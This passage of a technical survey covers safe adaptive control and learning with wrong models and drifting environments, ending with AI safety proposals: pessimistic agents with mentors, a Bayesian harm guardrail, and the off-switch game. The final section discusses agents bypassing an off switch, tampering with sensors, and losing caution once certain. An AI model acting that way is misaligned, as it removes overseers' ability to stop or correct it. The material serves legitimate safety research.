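At $x = 1$ the tank still keeps 50 per cent, but at $x = 0.5$ it keeps only 40 per cent. If the agent collects all its data at $x = 0.5$, its set for $a$ shrinks towards {0.4} and never becomes empty. When the tank later reaches $x = 1$, the agent allows an input of 0.5, which can take the tank to 1.1.

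Bayesian learning has the same weakness. Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models in the class that are closest to the truth, even if none of them is true. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts the data on average than the true model does. It doesn't measure how much harm a wrong model would cause.

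Suppose the slipping robot considers only slip rates of 0.1 and 0.5, but slips on a quarter of its steps. After 100 steps with 25 slips, Bayes' rule gives odds of 47 to 1 for the rate of 0.1. After 200 steps with 50 slips, the odds are about 2,200 to 1. The robot becomes almost certain of a rate less than half the true one. If it also removes improbable models permanently, it can't return to the more cautious rate of 0.5.

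Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it doesn't show that both fit badly, but a test on the residuals can show this. At a slip rate of 0.1, the robot would slip 10 times in 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so 25 slips are five standard deviations too many. The check that turned Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor away from the fan works on a similar principle. Such tests sometimes raise false alarms, and they can only detect errors in conditions the agent has experienced. In the tank with the wrong equation, every residual at $x = 0.5$ stays within the bound, so a test against that bound would not detect the error before the agent took the tank to $x = 1$.

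A designer who expects the equation to be slightly wrong can treat the model error as an extra disturbance. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the true curve lies at most 0.05 below the line $0.5x$ and never above it. A disturbance bound of 0.15 therefore covers both the model error and the real disturbance. With this bound, the data at $x = 0.5$ shrink the set to [0.3, 0.5], and the agent limits its input to 0.35 at $x = 1$. The tank then stays at or below 0.95, but the agent gives up 0.05 units of input. To choose the bound, the designer has to know how wrong the equation can be where the agent has no data.

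### Regret that never stops growing

A wrong model class also does harm in the linear quadratic regulator problem of the previous section. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies an agent that assumes its system is a weighted sum of known basis matrices and learns only the weights. For a cart that balances a pole, this reduces the number of unknowns from 20 to 5. But if the basis is slightly wrong, no choice of weights gives the true system. The agent acts on its best estimate and keeps no uncertainty set.

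Let $d$ be the distance between the assumed and the true basis. Lee and colleagues prove two bounds on expected regret, which are, without constants and dimension factors,

$$\log^2 T + \sqrt T\,\log T + \sqrt d\;T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log^2 T + d^2\,T .$$

The first bound applies when the agent has to add noise to its inputs to identify the weights, and the second applies when ordinary operation provides enough information. In both, the last term grows in proportion to time, so the bound allows a loss at every step, however long the agent learns. This loss is unavoidable unless the agent also corrects the basis.

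If all constants were 1, the term $d^2 T$ with $d = 0.1$ would take 10,000 steps to overtake the $\sqrt T$ regret of learning the whole system from scratch, while $\sqrt d\,T$ with $d = 0.05$ would take only 20. A wrong basis can therefore be useful early on, especially when the agent needs no extra exploration.

The cart and pole simulations show the same pattern, although Lee and colleagues ran them with settings outside the theorems' strict assumptions. When the agent had to explore, a basis error of 0.05 soon made it do worse than an agent learning from scratch. When agents did not need to explore, those with errors of 0.1 to 0.2 started with much less regret and fell behind only later. So did an agent whose basis came from data on five related systems, with an error of about 0.2. These results cover only control cost, since the problem has no safety limits.

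As a remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent could also estimate the full system from scratch and switch to that estimate once the estimate's confidence set is smaller than the known bound on the basis error. They leave the analysis to future work. The agent would have to compute both estimates and would still need a valid bound on the basis error.

### A guessed smoothness constant

Gaussian process intervals also depend on the designer's assumed limit $B$ on how rough the unknown function can be. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when $B$ is wrong. They ran SafeOpt, the algorithm that tries out controller settings, 10,000 times on one simulated function and counted the runs that included an unsafe trial.

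| How the algorithm sets the width of its intervals | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Formula with the true $B$ | 0 |
| Formula with a guess of $B = 2.5$, a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| Always two standard deviations | 2,862 |

The formula was set for a failure probability of 1 per cent, which would allow about 100 unsafe runs, but the wrong guess led to 13 times as many. The exact numbers apply only to this function, but the last row describes common practice. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the formula with a fixed multiple or a similar rule of thumb. In a separate test on 100 functions, each function left the two-standard-deviation band somewhere in an average of 27 per cent of its datasets, though the rate varied widely between functions.

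A very high guess for $B$ protects coverage, but it can make the intervals so wide that the algorithm finds no new setting it is allowed to try. It is also hard to know what counts as high. Estimating $B$ from the fitted function is risky for the same reason as using the largest residual. Tokmak and colleagues cite a finding that the fitted function is smoother than the true one, so this estimate is too low.

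The kernel can be wrong as well. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that the bounds can remain valid despite some errors, such as using the common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale shorter than the true one. For other errors, it gives wider intervals that restore coverage if the designer can bound the kernel error. One of these corrections grows with the number of measurements.

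Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, removes $B$ from the safety test. Like SafeOpt, it uses a limit $L$ on the function's slope to decide which settings near a tested one are safe. But it replaces the Gaussian process's lower bound on the tested setting's performance with $y - E$, where $y$ is the measured performance and $E$ is a limit on the measurement noise. The Gaussian process now only chooses which safe setting to try next, so its errors can waste trials but can't make them unsafe.

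This theorem holds with certainty, rather than with high probability, if both limits are correct. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof of thorough exploration, although it explored well in simulations. Those simulations took $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent, which a real designer could not do. Estimating $L$ by experiment would not solve this, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

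### Dynamics that the model leaves out

The best-known failure of this kind in control engineering involved controllers that adjusted a single estimate rather than a set. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined a wide class of adaptive controllers whose stability proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure. Real systems have fast dynamics that practical models leave out, such as vibrations or delays in a motor.

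In a simple case, the controller applies $u = \theta x + r$, where $r$ is the reference signal, and adjusts the gain $\theta$ at a rate of $-\gamma x e$. Here $e$ is the difference between the system's output and the desired output, and $\gamma$ is the speed of adaptation. If the model is right, $e$ fades and the gain settles. With unmodelled dynamics, no gain may remove the error completely. Suppose that $x$ and $e$ both keep oscillating at the same frequency $\omega$, with amplitudes $c$ and $b$ and a phase difference $\phi$. Their product is

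$$\tfrac12\, bc\,\big[\cos\phi - \cos(2\omega t + \phi)\big],$$

and its average is not zero unless $\cos\phi$ is. The gain therefore drifts in one direction for as long as the oscillation lasts. Under the designer's model, a stronger gain may always be stable, but in the real system it eventually excites the fast dynamics.

Rohrs and colleagues found that instability can be triggered by a reference signal that oscillates at certain frequencies, or by a persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one. They proved that the adaptation rule can turn a bounded error into an ever-growing signal. Their argument that this growth leads to instability was partly heuristic, and they supported it with simulations. In the 1983 version of their paper, they concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. In 1985 they limited this conclusion to the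 algorithms as published, and noted that varied inputs might overcome some of the problems. But they warned that the usual excitation condition is not enough, since the signals that caused the instability can satisfy it. The excitation has to be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, revisited the example with a hard limit on the gain. According to the simple model, a gain of magnitude 1 is ideal and any larger one is also stable. With the fast dynamics included, the system becomes unstable at a gain magnitude of about 17. They set the limit at 16.7 and simulated the system with a reference signal oscillating at 16.1 radians per second. Over 23 minutes, the gain drifted from 0.65 to near the limit, where it stayed. Without the limit, the system became unstable.

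They also proved that such a limit keeps all signals bounded for a whole class of unmodelled dynamics. But to choose the limit, the designer has to know roughly where the real system becomes unstable. Bounded signals also don't guarantee good control. With a large constant reference signal, the simulated system kept cycling without settling.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the idea of a tolerable model error to nonlinear systems. It proves that an adaptive controller remains stable, with known convergence rates, as long as the unmodelled part of the system stays below a threshold. If the model is a neural network, a larger network may leave a smaller error but can also lower the threshold, so better accuracy doesn't always make the controller more robust.

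### Margins calibrated to observed violations

A controller can also adjust its safety margin according to how often it breaks the limit. Let $V_t$ be 1 if the limit fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the acceptable violation rate. A simple rule for the margin $m$ is

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(V_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, each violation raises the margin by 0.0099 and each safe step lowers it by 0.0001. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

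$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t = \alpha + \frac{m_{T+1} - m_1}{\eta\, T} .$$

If the margin changes by no more than 0.1 overall, the violation rate after 10,000 steps is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. This calculation doesn't require a disturbance bound or a correct model, but the margin must stay within a limited range, so a large enough margin must be able to prevent violations. For a tank that starts each step at $x = 1$, with $a = 0.5$ known and a uniform disturbance, a margin that starts at 0.07 would rise to about 0.098.

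*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies online conformal prediction, a family of methods based on this kind of feedback, to the problem that SafeOpt addresses. It points out that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee under any fixed guess of $B$. The drawback of calibration is that the agent learns from real violations and the guarantee covers only their long-run rate, so a damaging failure on the first day is compatible with a rate of 1 per cent. If the target rate is zero, the rule above can never lower the margin, so the agent never becomes less cautious than it was at the start.

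Rare violations also make calibration slow. Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, warns that a well-protected system produces almost no violations to learn from, so the margin keeps shrinking until several occur in quick succession. Li's controller therefore also counts near misses and raises the target by their recent frequency to compensate. But if near misses make up 6 per cent of steps, they add 6 percentage points to both the measured rate and the target, so on average they cancel out and the correction still depends only on the rate of real violations.

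The paper's guarantees are also weaker than they look. The printed update formula lowers the margin after a violation, although the margin is described in the text as rising. The proof that the learned error set covers new disturbances has a gap, because it shows only that a missed case exceeds some fraction of the worst known case, not the worst known case itself. The proof also assumes valid Gaussian process bounds, so the problem of choosing $B$ returns. In simulations of a DC–DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another, Li reports that the controller met its target violation rate at a lower average cost than other robust and stochastic controllers. This is evidence that the design can work on that circuit, but the safety theorem remains unproved.

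## When the environment changes after the set has shrunk

An uncertainty set can exclude the true model even when the model class and the disturbance bound are both right. Suppose the tank's agent has narrowed $a$ to [0.45, 0.52]. Limescale then builds up and insulates the tank, so the true value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At $x = 1$ the agent's next observation is 0.60, which puts $a$ in [0.50, 0.70]. Each interval contained the true value when the agent measured it, but their intersection, [0.50, 0.52], contains the old value and not the current one. The agent still allows itself an input of 0.38, so the tank can reach 1.08.

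### Widening the set between observations

Control engineers usually repair this with a bound on how far the parameters can move in one step. After each cut and before the next, the agent widens the set by that amount:

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \big[(\Theta_t \cap \Delta_{t+1}) \oplus D\big] \cap \Omega .$$

Here $\Delta_{t+1}$ contains the parameters consistent with the newest observation, and $D$ contains the possible changes in one step. The operation $\oplus$ adds every change in $D$ to every member of the set, and $\Omega$ is a fixed set that the parameters never leave.

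If $a$ can drift by at most 0.01 per step, the set [0.45, 0.52] widens to [0.35, 0.62] after ten steps without informative data. The input limit falls from 0.38 to 0.28, which is safe for the new value of $a$, 0.6. After 48 such steps the set is back to [0, 1], and the agent has to start again.

Regular data stop the set from growing but can't shrink it to a point. An observation at $x = 1$ gives an interval of ±0.1, which widens to ±0.2 after ten steps. If $a$ in fact stays still, an observation more than 20 steps old no longer narrows the set. With uniform disturbances and an observation at $x = 1$ in every step, the set settles at an average width of about 0.12, and the agent gives up about 0.06 units of input for as long as it runs. At $x = 0.5$ the data are less informative, and the width settles at about 0.16. Reducing the drift to a quarter of its size would roughly halve the width.

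Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, widen each old observation separately. An observation $y_k$ from step $k$ restricts the current parameters $H$ to

$$|H^\top \varphi_k - y_k| \le \epsilon + (t-k)\,\bar\vartheta_k ,$$

where $\varphi_k$ lists the recent inputs, $\epsilon$ covers disturbance and measurement noise, and $\bar\vartheta_k$ is the most that one step of drift could change the prediction. (This is the symmetric case.) Since old restrictions become redundant anyway, the controller can drop them, which keeps the computation small.

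### Replanning when the sets are no longer nested

Robust adaptive MPC relies on nested sets to guarantee that it can always find a new plan. With drift, an update can enlarge the set, so the controller has to plan for the widening. If the set for $a$ is [0.45, 0.52] now, the plan allows for [0.44, 0.53] one step later and [0.43, 0.54] two steps later. At the next step, the controller widens the set by the planned 0.01 at each end, and the new observation can only shrink the widened set.

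Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, write $\Theta_{k|t}$ for the set that the controller predicts at step $t$ for a later step $k$. They prove that

$$\Theta_{k|t+1} \subseteq \Theta_{k|t} .$$

The shifted-plan argument only needs the successive predictions for any one future step to be nested, and they are, even though the current sets are not. The plan must also end in a region that is safe for every parameter in $\Omega$. This makes the plan more cautious, but Tanaskovic and colleagues point out that a longer plan reduces the effect on the first few inputs.

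A sudden jump breaks the bound on drift. Tanaskovic and colleagues suggest treating an empty set as a fault alarm and restarting from $\Omega$. The alarm can come too late, as it can when the disturbance bound is too low. If someone fits a lid that raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.7 while the set is [0.45, 0.52], an input of 0.38 takes the tank over its limit in nine cases out of ten. The feasibility proof also doesn't cover the restart, because the old plan was safe only for the smaller sets.

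### Tests on water tanks, a drifting offset and a jammed solar panel

Tanaskovic and colleagues simulated three connected water tanks whose valves changed position over time. Their controller kept the water levels within all limits. A second controller used the same planning method but a single least-squares model with a forgetting factor of 0.9, which multiplies the weight of each observation by 0.9 at every step. It was less cautious and broke the limits.

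Bujarbaruah and colleagues studied a system with known dynamics and an unknown, drifting offset, such as a push from the wind. Each coordinate of the offset stayed within ±0.5 and could change by 0.05 per step, and the noise stayed within ±0.1. One measurement therefore confines each coordinate to an interval 0.3 wide, whatever the state, so the controller doesn't need to excite the system to learn the offset. The controller kept the system within its limits in all 100 simulated runs. A second version, allowed to break the limits with a probability of 40 per cent, did so about 18 per cent of the time and had a 13 per cent lower average cost.

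They also claim that the total error of a single best estimate is bounded by the initial error and the noise, as it would be if the offset were constant. Their proof omits a positive term for the drift, so the bound does not hold in general. The safety proof doesn't depend on this bound.

Gao, Danielson and colleagues (2025), in *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC*, applied the idea to a spacecraft whose robot arm must free a jammed solar panel without damaging it. The hinge's stiffness and damping and the effective grasp position all vary over time. The uncertainty set is a polytope with 45 faces in fixed directions, and the controller moves every face outwards between cuts. In a zero-gravity simulation, the three parameters followed sine waves, changing by at most 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 per step. The controller stayed within its limits and tracked the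 parameters more closely than an adaptive MPC scheme designed for constant parameters. In a laboratory test with two robot arms, the new controller kept the forces within the safe range, while a standard feedback controller and a conventional adaptive controller did not. These comparisons are mostly plots of individual runs, so they don't show how reliable the advantage is.

Sometimes the designer knows that the system changes periodically, as well as how fast it can change. Xie, Berberich and Allgöwer (2026) cover this case in *Adaptive Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Time-Varying Systems*. In their example, the system repeats every 12 steps, and its matrices may move by up to 0.115 per step within a ball of radius 0.22. After four steps the drift bound exceeds the ball's diameter, so an observation that old adds nothing to the prior knowledge. But an observation exactly 12 steps old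 is almost as informative as a new one.

### A narrow set of models that never existed

Reinforcement learning agents often handle change by using a sliding window, which means estimating transition probabilities from only the last $W$ steps. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows that this can produce a narrow uncertainty set that contains none of the real environments.

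Their example amounts to two rooms with two doors each. At any time, one door in each room leads to the other room, and the other door leads back into the same room. The working doors swap three times, which divides the window into four equal parts of $\tau$ steps:

1. The agent starts in room 1 and keeps trying door 1, which does not work.
2. The doors swap, so its next try takes it to room 2. There it keeps trying door 2, which does not work now.
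3. The doors swap back, and the agent switches to door 1 of room 2, which does not work now either.
4. The doors swap again, and its next try takes it back to room 1, where it keeps trying door 2 in vain.

With $\tau = 100$, door 1 has worked once in 101 tries in each room, and door 2 has never worked in 99. In the estimated model, changing rooms therefore takes 101 steps on average, although one step was always enough. More data make this worse, because the confidence region shrinks around the wrong average. With a million steps in each part and ten million steps in total, the probability that a door works can be at most about 0.012 under Cheung and colleagues' formula. Even in the most favourable model in the region, changing rooms then takes about 86 steps. An optimistic agent may conclude that a reward in the other room isn't worth the trip.

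A robust agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a floor's slip rate alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 in long phases. If a window of 1,000 steps covers both phases equally, it gives an interval of about 0.30 ± 0.03, so the robot doesn't plan for the 0.5 rate that it faces half the time.

### Confidence widening and its price

Cheung and colleagues' remedy is to add a constant $\eta$ to the radius of the region:

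$$\|p - \hat p\|_1 \le \text{rad} + \eta .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the region always includes a model in which a door works with probability at least 0.05, so changing rooms in that model takes at most 20 steps on average. This makes an optimistic agent bolder but would make a robust controller more cautious.

They measure performance by dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy for the environment as it is at each step. Let $B$ be the variation budget, which adds up the largest changes in rewards and transition probabilities over all $T$ steps. Let $D$ be the diameter, the longest expected time that an agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. Without dimension and logarithmic factors, the main terms of their bound are

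$$\frac{BW}{\eta} + D\Big(BW + \frac{T}{\sqrt W} + T\eta\Big).$$

The terms in brackets come from outdated data, estimation error and the extra optimism. The first term covers the periods in which even the widened region misses the current environment. This happens only if the environment has moved by more than $\eta$ within a window. The budget allows this only about $B/\eta$ times, and each time affects about $W$ steps.

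The best choice is $W = \sqrt{T/B}$ and $\eta = \sqrt{BW/T}$, which gives regret of order $D\,B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For a million steps and $B = 1$, the window is 1,000 steps, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the regret is about 32,000 times $D$. If the environment keeps drifting at a constant rate, the average loss per step does not shrink over time. It is proportional to the fourth root of the drift rate, so drift that is 16 times slower only halves the loss.

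The agent doesn't need the widening if, for every pair of states, there is an action that leads from the first to the second with at least some fixed probability throughout the run. No door in the rooms meets this condition. A shop that restocks its shelves can meet it, provided every level of demand always has some chance of occurring. When the condition holds, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

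### Windows, forgetting, resets and permanent margins

A window or a forgetting factor makes estimates lag behind a drifting parameter. Suppose the tank's $a$ rises by 0.01 at every step and the agent averages its last ten observations at $x = 1$. The usual 95 per cent interval is ±0.036, but the average lags 0.045 behind the latest value. A forgetting factor of 0.9 gives an interval of ±0.026 and a lag of 0.09. A window of 19 steps gives the same interval and lag. If $a$ jumps instead, that window contains only new data after 19 steps, while the estimate with the forgetting factor still gives 14 per cent of its weight to old data.

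Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, derive the corresponding error bound for Gaussian processes:

$$|f_n - \mu| \le \beta\,\sigma + \xi \sum_{s=m}^{n-1} \|f_{s+1} - f_s\| ,$$

where $f_n$ is the current dynamics and the model uses data from episodes $m$ to $n-1$. The usual interval has only the first term, so it can be narrow while the error is large. In a simulated pendulum whose maximum torque suddenly fell, learners that emptied their data buffer periodically or used a sliding window recovered, while one that kept all its data did not. These learners leave out the second term when choosing a policy, because it is the same for every policy. An agent with a safety limit could not leave it out, since the term changes how much margin the agent needs.

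Change detection avoids discarding good data while the environment is stable. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) runs an ordinary learning algorithm and occasionally inserts probing episodes with random actions. It tests whether the average rewards or transitions in these episodes have shifted, and resets the learner and all its data when a test signals a change. Probing is necessary because a good learner rarely tries actions it estimates to be inferior. Random actions can be dangerous, though, so the method would need a safety filter in a system with hard limits.

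Small changes take longer to detect. If the designer accepts roughly one false alarm in 1,000 steps, a robot needs about 30 steps to notice that its slip rate has jumped from 0.2 to 0.5, but about 250 to notice a jump to 0.3. Until then, it acts on the old set. An agent can be protected on the first step after a jump only if it has been cautious all along. If the set for $a$ always extends to 0.7, the tank stays safe when a lid is fitted, but the agent gives up 0.2 units of input for as long as there is no lid.

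| Method | What the designer must know | Under slow drift | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening at each step | Largest change per step, and the set $\Omega$ | Keeps the truth in the set | May fail until the set becomes empty |
| Sliding window | A suitable length, which depends on the rate of change | Lags behind | Recovers once the old data have left the window |
| Forgetting factor | A suitable factor, for the same reason | Lags behind | Old data fade gradually |
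| Detection with resets | An acceptable false-alarm rate; the proofs also need changes that are far apart and visible | May miss small changes | Recovers after a delay, starting from a wide set |
| Permanent minimum width | Largest total change to protect against | Safe while the change stays within the margin | Safe at once if the jump fits within the margin |

### When nobody knows the rate of change

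Most of these methods need a number that describes future changes. Cheung and colleagues give one way to avoid this when the goal is to maximise reward. Their second algorithm divides the run into blocks and chooses a pair of $W$ and $\eta$ for each, favouring pairs that earned more in earlier blocks. Its regret is of the same order as with a known budget, with $B$ replaced by $B + 1$.

Not knowing the variation budget can increase regret even more. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) considers an agent that chooses among several processes, each of which keeps changing state whether or not the agent chooses it. The paper gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when the variation budget is estimated. But its printed bound contains the terms $T/J^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{TJ}$, where $J$ is a setting of the estimation step, and the larger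 of these terms is at least of order $T^{4/5}$ for any $J$.

For sudden changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$ over $T$ episodes with $N$ changes, for an algorithm that is not given $N$. They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The upper bound assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect and that random actions reach every state. Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof for MASTER, the previous leading algorithm of this kind, and calculated that MASTER's detector could not trigger before about $10^{19}$ episodes in their simplest test.

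DARLING earned the most reward on all ten of its paper's benchmarks, under both drift and jumps. It is less clear how much the detector contributed. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the paper's formula initially prescribes one probing episode in about 2,600, while in the fastest test the environment changed every 76 episodes on average. The detector could not have followed the individual changes in a problem of that size, so much of the performance probably came from the underlying learner.

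*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) points out that an inferior option can become the best one without any change in the rewards of the option the agent is using, so the agent won't notice unless it checks. The paper derives the best possible trade-off between the loss from checking when nothing changes and the loss after one hidden improvement. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 trips and loses 0.2 each time it tests a slower route. If it tests that route every 100 trips, it loses 20 in total. If the route later becomes better than the usual one by 0.2, the robot loses up to another 20 before it finds out. Testing every 1,000 trips instead reduces the first loss to 2 but raises the second to as much as 200.

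In other problems, ordinary operation reveals the change. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies controllers that keep an output near its target, with no penalty on control effort. Under the right controller, the output differs from its target only by noise, so a rise above the noise level can signal a change without any probing. For a restricted class of jumps that this test can detect, regret grows only logarithmically.

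These results on unknown rates of change bound the total loss, which allows the agent to perform badly for a while as it learns about a change. A hard limit does not allow this, so the designer has to bound the change before it happens.

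## AI agents whose caution rests on uncertainty

A controller with an accurate model of its tank doesn't need to stay far below the limit, so engineers want its caution to fade as it learns. Some AI safety proposals, however, rely on caution that comes from uncertainty to prevent harm. Their agents avoid disasters, or let people switch them off, because they are unsure how the world works or what people want. That protection may disappear if the agents learn enough to become certain.

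### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The simplest way to keep an agent from causing disasters would be to give it a list of them, but in a complex environment nobody can write the whole list. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore designed an idealised agent that is wary of anything new. It has a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

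1. It updates its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, for example 95 per cent.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value over these models. Call this value $Y$. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes the value $X$ that this mentor would achieve in this world.
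5. If $X$ exceeds $Y$ plus a positive random number, or if $Y = 0$, it asks the mentor to choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Steps 2 and 3 give a robust policy for an uncertainty set that the agent rebuilds at every timestep, so an excluded model can return to the set. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on its mentor to demonstrate useful actions it would not have tried itself.

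Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause such an event for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

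### Which part of the caution fades

Suppose nobody has ever opened the sprinkler valve in a robot's warehouse. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ be an otherwise identical model in which all rewards are zero forever once someone opens the valve. Both models make the same predictions until the valve is opened, so no data gathered before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. As long as $\mu_E$ stays in the uncertainty set, opening the valve has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot either finds something better to do or asks its mentor.

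If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the copy, the probability that the robot ever opens the valve first is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

If the copy has a prior probability of one in 100,000, the robot has to keep 99.99999 per cent of its belief in the set to bring this bound down to 1 per cent. The copy of a more complicated event usually has a lower prior probability, so the robot needs an even higher $\beta$. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps, because the data raise the probability of the true model and the copy's probability rises in proportion.

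The agent therefore loses its caution about familiar behaviour. All the models in its set come to make the same predictions about the policy it follows, and it hardly ever asks for help. It stays cautious about first-time events because its own experience contains no evidence about them. If the mentor opens the valve once and the rewards continue, $\mu_E$ is refuted and the agent loses this caution too.

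This lasting caution makes the agent avoid new events whether or not they are harmful. If opening the valve were the best way to clean the floor, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would never discover this on its own. The theorem also does not rule out disasters that the mentor causes, or guarantee that the agent won't repeat them.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The first assumption is easy to satisfy if the agent considers every computable environment, but then nobody can compute its beliefs in practice. Cohen and Hutter accept this intractability to get such general results. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

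### A simpler version with a rate

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the explicit worst case with a prior that allows a large loss of $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. If $L = 100$ and the agent gives a new scheme a 98 per cent chance of the maximum value of 1 and a 2 per cent chance of permanent loss, the scheme is worth $0.98 - 2 = -1.02$. The agent therefore prefers any familiar plan with a positive value. If its best plan is worth $-1$ or less, a mentor takes over.

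A mentor also takes over at random times, so the agent sees good strategies it would not have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's squared shortfalls against the best mentor sum to order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that a mentor, not the agent's own policy, will be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event.

The mentors' share of the work slowly approaches zero. At step $t$, the agent starts a mentor period with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the period lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the mentors would still handle about 70 per cent of the steps after a million steps, and 26 per cent after a billion. Like its predecessor, the agent is idealised and nobody can run it exactly.

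### Bounding the probability of harm

A pessimistic set can also help check another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives the action too high a probability of harm. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

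Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and predict harm from some action with probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.6, respectively. The weighted average prediction is 0.017. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and reports a risk of 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also keeps the third and reports 0.6.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reported risk is never below the true risk for any action, even if the data are not independent. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and all theories predict different data, belief concentrates on the true theory and the unnecessary caution fades, as it does in control.

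Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions, where a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. A small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, while a large $\alpha$ blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as using the average prediction. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, a value in the overcautious range. They list this overcaution among the open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the beliefs.

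Their analysis also identifies another kind of caution that data cannot remove. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. Both make the same predictions as long as the sensors work, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both are likely to stay in the set. If tampering with the sensors is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

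### The off-switch game

In the proposals so far, the agent is unsure about the world. An agent can also be unsure about its goal, which can give it a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good its planned action is. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, where switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

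A perfectly informed human stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative. Compared with the robot's best choice on its own, waiting is therefore worth

$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) .$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, because waiting lets the robot learn from the human's decision.

The value of waiting shrinks quickly as the robot learns. The table assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is normally distributed with a mean of 1. In the last column, the human presses the switch for no reason once in 100 times and otherwise decides correctly.

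| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Value of waiting, perfect human | Value of waiting, 1 per cent random presses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | −0.0058 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.0100 |

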